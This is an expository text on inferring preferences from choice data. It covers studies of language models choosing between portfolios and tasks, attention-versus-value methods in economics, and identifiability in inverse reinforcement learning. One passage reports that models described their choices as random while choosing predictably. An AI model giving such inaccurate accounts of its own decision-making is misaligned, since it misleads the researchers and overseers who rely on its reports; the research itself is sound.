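With some models, a researcher can see the choice probabilities without collecting any votes. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a numerical score, called a logit, and the softmax rule turns these scores into the probabilities used to pick the next token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the scores for "A" and "B" as the values of two investment portfolios. They could read the scores directly for seven models and relied mainly on repeated choices for the other five.

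The researchers assumed that a portfolio's value is

$$V = \mu - b\,(\sigma_p^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is its expected return in per cent, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its return and $b$ measures risk aversion. Every model was risk averse, with $b$ between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 7% with a standard deviation of 10%. A model takes the riskier one if its $b$ is below 0.0035, so the models in the study would disagree about this choice.

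The menus never included keeping the money in cash, so any prediction about cash comes from the assumed formula. The formula gives cash, which has no return and no risk, a value of zero. The riskier portfolio would then be worth 6.9 more than cash to a model with a $b$ of 0.0031, and 1.4 less than cash to a model with a $b$ of 0.0114.

Adding cash may have changed the odds between the other options, although the softmax rule implies that it would not. Buchanan and Foster tested for this kind of change by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds stayed the same, and the averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The choice probabilities within each prompt follow the softmax rule exactly, but adding a third option changes the prompt and therefore the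 scores the model gives the options. A "neither" option could do the same, so choices from a menu without one may not show how a model would choose between the same tasks if it could refuse.

The models also didn't always choose a permitted label. Llama 3.1 70B gave about 24% of the probability to other tokens. Some of these could be the start of a refusal, but some could be formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter. For models whose scores the researchers could not read, their method uses only the valid answers, so it discards any information in the others.

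### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices may not come from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Nearly all the results were inconsistent with one ranking plus independent noise, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

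The researchers' explanation is that a model switches between rankings. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time and C over A two thirds of the time. The combined choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. A mixture of rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

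The models often said that they could not choose and were picking at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by assuming that, with probability $\alpha$, the choice is a fair coin toss:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the score of option $i$ in the ranking the model is using. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a 90% preference appears as 74%. This keeps refusals from making the preferences look weaker than they are, but it gives refusal no value of its own. A model that finds both options unacceptable looks the same as one that has no opinion.

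Results on the moral dilemmas varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B seemed to use one ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use almost five. The DeepSeek-R1 figure is doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less reliable at five in the researchers' own tests. Several models also seemed to use more than one ranking of city populations, although only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes placed Denver near the top and sometimes near the bottom. Multiple rankings can therefore reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values.

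### What the observer controls

Experiments on AI systems avoid some of the difficulties of studying couriers and shoppers. The researcher writes the menu, so the data can't leave out a rival app. Each fresh session starts with no memory of the last, so the researcher can repeat exactly the same choice thousands of times. But repetition removes only sampling error, so a choice probability known to be exactly 55% could still come from a small difference in value with little noise in the choices, or from a large difference with a lot of noise.

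A model may also not consider every option in the prompt, so its choice set can be smaller than the menu it was shown. In Wang and colleagues' test of professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1, so the second task had little chance of being chosen, whatever it was. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any particular task, but it can't reveal a preference between tasks that the model barely compared. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases on average, perhaps because they considered both options more fully.

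That reasoning can include alternatives that do not appear in the recorded choice. A model might consider declining or asking for more information, then write "A" because the prompt requires a letter. The final answer would be the same if the model had never considered declining.

A company that provides a model may also filter its responses. Suppose a model picks task A 55% of the time and task B 45% of the time, and a filter blocks 40% of the responses to B. The researcher receives 55 responses to A for every 27 to B and infers a difference of 0.71, when the model's own choices imply 0.20. As with the courier's missing trips, whether a response is missing depends on the choice, so collecting more responses would not correct the error.

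Even recorded refusals are hard to interpret because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A refusal may show that the model values declining more than doing the task, or only that training has ruled out a task the model would otherwise choose. The two explanations can produce the same record unless researchers vary what the model gives up by refusing.

### Whether the choices are evidence of values

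Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences. The evidence for preferences in this sense is fairly strong. The 20 models largely agreed about kinds of question, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Buchanan and Foster found that 86% to 100% of the chains of comparisons they checked were consistent, depending on the model. Chawla and colleagues got less orderly results, but found patterns that predict new choices.

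Wang and colleagues also argue that many of these preferences are *emergent*, meaning that training goals don't explain them. Developers have no obvious reason to make a model dislike alphabetising words or real estate work, and customers often want help with tedious tasks. If the preferences don't just reflect what developers asked for, there is more reason to attribute them to the models themselves. However, the researchers had no versions of the models from before this later training, so they could not test where the preferences came from.

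Having to perform the chosen task makes the experiment more realistic than a survey. It gives a person a reason to choose carefully, because a longer task takes more of their time, but it is less clear that it does the same for a model. The researchers measured a model's effort by the number of tokens it produced, and acknowledge that this may not capture whatever exertion is for a model. Models might also prefer leisure questions simply because they are familiar, since they lead to the kind of text that models already tend to write.

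The exact match between language models and the softmax rule is not evidence of values either. A model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" also gives each token a score and applies the same rule, but that doesn't show that it values Paris more than Lyon. Whether the scores for two portfolios represent values depends on how they change when the portfolios change. They responded sensibly to higher returns and lower risk, which supports interpreting them as values. But they were also affected by the order of the options and by a third option that no sensible investor would take, and this counts against that interpretation.

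Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its choices matched a target level of risk aversion. One version was almost indifferent to risk and another was clearly averse to it. A model's choices may therefore reflect what someone trained it to choose, and the choices alone don't show whether anything is worth more to the model as a result. The resulting preferences could still be real, since people also acquire values from their upbringing.

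## Data that narrow the range of possible values

The language models that chose between portfolios could not keep the money in cash, so their choices did not show whether they would have chosen any portfolio over cash. An experimenter can test this kind of preference by offering an alternative of known value and varying that value across trials.

### A payment as the alternative

Suppose an app offers couriers a choice between a job and a sure payment, and sets the payment at random. The share who take the job is 90% when the payment is $0, 60% when it is $10 and 25% when it is $20. If couriers take the job whenever it is worth more to them than the payment, 60% of them value the job at more than $10 and 25% at more than $20. So the median value is between $10 and $20, whatever the shape of the distribution. Testing more payments between $10 and $20 would narrow that range.

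An analyst who assumes a normal distribution can get a single figure. The normal curve that fits the first two shares has a median of $12.46. Under that curve, 22% of couriers would take the job over $20, which is fairly close to the recorded 25%. This comparison at the third payment is a rough test of the assumed shape.

Researchers can instead ask couriers for their *reservation price*, the lowest payment they would take in place of the job. Couriers then have a reason to exaggerate, but a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 removes that reason. The courier names a price, and a computer draws a payment at random. The courier gets the payment if it is at least the named price, and otherwise does the job.

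Suppose the job is worth $13 to a courier. If she names $16 and draws $15, she has to do the job and misses the better payment. She can also lose by naming too little, since naming $10 and drawing $11 gives her $11 instead of the job. Naming $13 avoids both mistakes, but only couriers who understand the procedure will realize that. In a laboratory experiment by Abaluck and Adams, which carried out one randomly selected choice per person, 30% of participants failed a question about how the scheme worked.

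### When another alternative remains

An unseen alternative can distort these figures. Suppose every courier has a rival order worth $12, and anyone who takes the payment must give up that order. Raising the payment from $0 to $10 then changes nobody's decision, because the rival order is worth more than either payment. If half the couriers take the job whether the payment is $0 or $10, the analyst may conclude that the job is worth less than nothing to the other half. The lack of any response between $0 and $10 is a clue to the unseen alternative, but it would be harder to spot if rival orders varied in value.

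Choices still give some bounds on values when the outside options are not observed. A courier who takes the job over a $10 payment values it at more than $10, whatever else they could have done. If 25% of couriers take the job over a $20 payment, 55% take the payment and 20% do something else, then between 25% and 45% value the job at more than $20. The median value is therefore below $20, but to conclude this the analyst needs to know who took the payment and who did neither.

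The problem is worse if couriers can take both the payment and the rival order. A courier who values the job at $25 will then give it up for $15, because the payment and the $12 rival order are worth $27 in total. The payments measure how much more the job is worth than the rival order, so the measured value falls by $1 for each extra $1 the rival order is worth.

It is unclear what a payment would be worth to a language model. Researchers could instead vary the length of a fixed alternative task, but they would learn only how other tasks compare with that one.

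### Separating attention from value

In these data, a courier who never noticed a job looks the same as one who refused it. To separate attention from value, analysts often look for a variable that affects only one of them, much like the excluded variable in Heckman's correction.

A shopper who always sees the cheap peanuts but values them 0.55 units less than the flashy pack buys them on 37% of trips. So does a shopper who sees them only half the time but values them 1 unit more than the flashy pack. Suppose a price cut makes the cheap pack worth 1 unit more without making it easier to notice. The first shopper would now buy it on 61% of trips and the second on only 44%, because the price cut has no effect on trips when the shopper doesn't see the pack.

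The method fails if the price cut also attracts attention. Suppose the cut comes with a bright label that raises the share of trips on which the second shopper sees the pack from 50% to 60%. The shopper would then buy it on 53% of trips. An analyst who overlooked the label's effect would infer that the shopper saw the pack on 71% of trips both before and after the price cut, and valued it only 0.05 more than the flashy one.

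A variable that affects only attention can also help. If a display ensured that the shopper saw both packs on every trip, the cheap one's share would rise to 73%, which would show the preference directly. Advertising is often used as such a variable, but Abaluck and Adams doubt that it only informs people that a product exists.

### Asymmetric responses to prices

In the 2021 version of their work, Abaluck and Adams let prices affect both attention and value. They use the fact that, in standard models in which people compare every option, raising one product's price by $1 moves as many buyers to a second product as raising the second product's price by $1 moves to the first. If prices also affect attention, the two numbers can differ.

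Suppose half of an insurer's customers compare its two plans, and the rest keep their current plan without looking. Those who compare split evenly, so 25% of all customers take the other plan. A $1 increase in either price makes 1% of those who compare change their choice, so if the other plan becomes $1 more expensive, it loses 0.5% of all customers to the current plan.

If the current plan becomes $1 more expensive, the same 0.5% move in the opposite direction. The increase also prompts another 2% of customers to compare the plans, and half of them choose the other one. The other plan therefore gains 1.5% of all customers.

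Let $m$ be the share of customers who compare, $s_0$ and $s_1$ the market shares of the current plan and the other plan, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ their prices. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\frac{\partial m}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_1}\left(\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_1}\right).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $(0.015-0.005)/0.25$, or 4%, which matches the rise in $m$ from 50% to 52%.

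This formula gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams assume either that attention follows a particular curve or that everyone compares plans once the current plan is expensive enough. They suggest testing the second assumption by checking whether responses become symmetric at high prices. But responses would also become symmetric if a fifth of customers never compared plans at any price. A better check would be whether the current plan eventually loses all its customers.

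The method cannot detect inattention that is unrelated to prices. A shopper who overlooks the peanuts half the time, whatever they cost, responds to prices as symmetrically as one who always sees them. Asymmetry can also have other causes, such as people caring more about a dollar's difference in the price of one product than of another. Ten products give analysts 45 pairs of price responses to compare and at most ten effects of price on attention, so they can test whether attention explains the whole pattern of asymmetry.

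### The bookstore experiment

To test the method, Abaluck and Adams gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices from random selections of ten bookstore products. Prices were random too, and expensive products were more likely to appear. After the last choice, each student received the product they had chosen in one randomly selected round and whatever remained of the $25.

The researchers knew which products had appeared each time but did not include this information when fitting the method. They fitted the method in two ways, by maximising the likelihood of the choices and by matching simulated price responses to the real ones.

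| Estimate | Effect of price on value | Effect of price on the chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| Using the actual choice sets | −0.173 | 0.15 |
| Assuming that students saw all ten products | −0.054 | – |
| Their method, maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |
| Their method, matched price responses | −0.157 | 0.133 |

The standard model estimated the effect of price on value at less than a third of its actual size. Students bought expensive products partly because those products appeared more often, but the model attributed these purchases to students not much minding higher prices. The new method's estimates of both effects were close to correct, although its estimates for products that rarely appeared were imprecise.

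The students' tastes were real, but the researchers generated the choice sets using the same rule that their method assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when attention follows that rule, but it does not test whether shoppers' attention follows it. The students also had to take a product, so their choices could not show whether they would have preferred to keep the whole $25.

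Abaluck and Adams studied Medicare drug insurance, where 94% of customers in their sample kept the previous year's plan. Customers' decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to other plans' premiums. The researchers estimate that automatically moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring negligible benefits on average, because the effort of learning to use a new plan would largely offset the savings. They estimate large benefits from moving only people who would save at least $300.

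### Several choices from the same hidden set

Repeated choices can separate attention from value without any change in prices. Suppose one brand accounts for 20% of cereal purchases. Every household might consider it and pick it 20% of the time, or only a quarter of households might consider it and pick it 80% of the time. Sales in any one week are the same in both cases, but over three purchases, 0.8% of households would buy it every time in the first case and 12.8% in the second.

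In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) prove that an analyst with at least three choices from each household can recover which choice sets exist, how common each one is and how often households with that set choose each option. The result does not assume a rule for how the sets form, and households with different sets can have different tastes. But each household's set must stay the same, and its choices from that set must be independent of one another.

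It also requires *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible choice sets occur. Five brands can form 31 sets, but three purchases per household can distinguish at most five of them. Sparsity is enough if the sets are nested, as when people with a bicycle can reach every restaurant that pedestrians can, and people with a car can reach all of those and more. It is also enough if each set contains an option that no other set has. With $n$ brands, $2n+1$ purchases per household make sparsity unnecessary, or eleven for five brands.

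The independence assumption is harder to accept. Suppose every household considers the brand, but only a quarter like it. Those households buy it 80% of the time, and the rest dislike it and never buy it. Their purchases would look the same as if only a quarter of households considered the brand. Aguiar and Kashaev's model does not allow lasting differences in taste between households with the same choice set, so it would treat the households that dislike the brand as not considering it. They relax independence to let one purchase affect the next, which requires at least five purchases, but the problem remains.

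One study applied the method to three consecutive cereal purchases by each of 47,509 American households. About 40% of households considered all five brand groups, and about 16% considered only one. About 58% considered Quaker, while about 80% considered each of the other four. In the largest market, General Mills sold more than Kellogg, but households that considered all five brand groups chose Kellogg slightly more often.

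Allowing for hidden sets also changed the estimated response to prices. A model in which every household considered every option predicted that a 1% increase in Quaker's price would reduce its sales in the largest market by 2.4%. The predicted reduction was 0.7% when the model allowed for hidden sets.

These estimates are less certain than one might expect from the number of households, because the researchers estimated choice sets separately for 34 markets, which averaged about 1,400 households each. In their simulations with 2,000 households and nested sets, the method recovered all five sets only 29% of the time, though it usually recovered at least four. The researchers also included only households that bought cereal on every recorded trip, so these data can't be used to estimate how much anyone preferred a brand to buying no cereal.

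### The same rewards in different environments

We cannot tell from more records of the same kind whether going home from downtown is worth 0 or −3 to the courier. Offering the courier money to stop work downtown does not help either, because a courier who accepts still has to get home from there.

The analyst needs to see what the courier does when the same actions lead to different places. For example, if job A ended in the suburbs, the courier would choose it 29% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second.

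Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments can be enough in general. They assume softmax choices, known action probabilities and transitions, and a reward function that is the same in both environments. The environments must differ in their transitions or discount factors so that

$$\Phi_1(s) - \beta_1 E_1[\Phi_1(s') \mid s,a] = \Phi_2(s) - \beta_2 E_2[\Phi_2(s') \mid s,a]$$

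holds for every state and action only if $\Phi_1$ or $\Phi_2$ is constant. Each side is potential shaping in one of the environments, so the condition rules out any change that would go unnoticed in both, apart from adding a constant to every reward. Either one reward function fits both sets of behaviour, up to that constant, or none does.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix. The equations form the matrix, which has one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

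No number of environments is enough to determine a person's values if part of the state changes independently of everything the person does. For example, a courier might enjoy every rainy hour 5 units less, whatever they are doing. Since the courier cannot affect the weather, this never changes their decisions. An analyst can still predict which jobs the courier will take, but not how much the courier would give up to live somewhere drier.

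Changing the environment can help even when one of the alternatives is unknown. When the company did not know that couriers could leave for a rival app, it overestimated job A's value relative to job B's by 0.53. If it made both jobs end in the suburbs, couriers would have the same options after either job. They would then choose A and B equally often, and the company would correctly infer that the jobs were worth the same.

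The company could also compare this figure with the 79.5% who chose A when it ended downtown. The comparison implies that being downtown is worth 1.51 more than being in the suburbs, but the recorded actions account for only 0.92 of that. The remaining 0.59 comes from the rival app, although an incorrect discount factor could produce a similar gap. The calculation also assumes that changing the destination does not change the job in other ways, such as by making the trip longer.

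Small changes in the environment give unreliable estimates. If job A ended in the suburbs only one time in ten, the effect on choices would be a tenth as large, and an error of 0.05 in the log odds would become an error of about 0.5 in the estimated difference between the two places. Cao and colleagues warn of this sensitivity in general terms. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the observer can choose the environments, a small number of well-chosen experiments can recover as much of the reward function as any experiments could.

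Unknown discount factors also make values harder to infer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a simple test with two demonstrators who discounted the future differently. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward function fitted the behaviour, up to a constant, but about 40% of these reward functions had large errors on new tasks.

### Asking what people considered

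Researchers can also record what people looked at, or ask them what they considered. Abaluck and Adams cite studies that used surveys and eye-tracking, but repeat the economist Xavier Gabaix's warning that such data are related to attention and do not measure it directly. For example, a shopper can look at a pack without considering it, or rule out a brand before reaching the shelf.

People's answers can also be wrong, because they may forget options they rejected quickly or name brands they know but did not compare. If the shopper who saw the cheap peanuts on half of trips reported seeing them on 70%, an analyst who believed this would infer that the cheap pack was worth only 0.09 more than the flashy one, when the true difference is 1. A rough report can still show which pack the shopper prefers. If the analyst is confident only that the true share of trips is between 50% and 70%, the difference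 is between 0.09 and 1, so the shopper prefers the cheap pack.

Researchers studying an AI system sometimes have a written record of the model's reasoning, but this may not reveal the choice set. A model can mention an option that has no effect on its answer, or be influenced by one it never mentions. Models' descriptions of how they choose are also doubtful. In Chawla and colleagues' study, models described their choices as random but chose in predictable ways.

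An AI system's report is easier to check than a person's. If a model reports ignoring an option, the researcher can delete that option and repeat the choice thousands of times. A change in the odds between the other options would be evidence against the report. This evidence would not be conclusive, because deleting an option also changes the prompt. The researcher should therefore compare the effect with that of small changes in wording.

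### Choosing between the methods

The best kind of data depends on whether the analyst wants a ranking, a level or a measure of attention.

| Data | Ranking of options | Level relative to the outside option | Attention | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying a known payment | Yes, if each option is tested against payments | Yes | No | No unseen alternative affects the choice |
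| Asymmetric price responses | Yes | Only if the data include people who choose nothing | Yes | Only attention causes the asymmetry |
| Repeated choices | Within each choice set | Only if the data include people who choose nothing | Yes | Tastes do not differ persistently within a choice set |
| Different environments | Yes, including between states | Only if the outside option is a recorded action | No | Rewards stay the same when the environment changes |
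| Reported choice sets | Yes, when combined with choices | Only if the reports and choices include the outside option | Yes | The reports are accurate enough |

Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against designing a model's assumptions just to make the desired quantity identifiable. The warning applies to every row of this table, but sometimes the data limit the error that a wrong assumption can cause. In the payment experiment, some of the couriers who did not take the job may not have noticed it. However, 90% took it when the payment was $0, so at most 10% failed to notice it then. If the payment does not affect who notices the job, between 60% and 70% of couriers value it at more than $10, and between 25% and 35% at more than $20, so the median value is still between $10 and $20.
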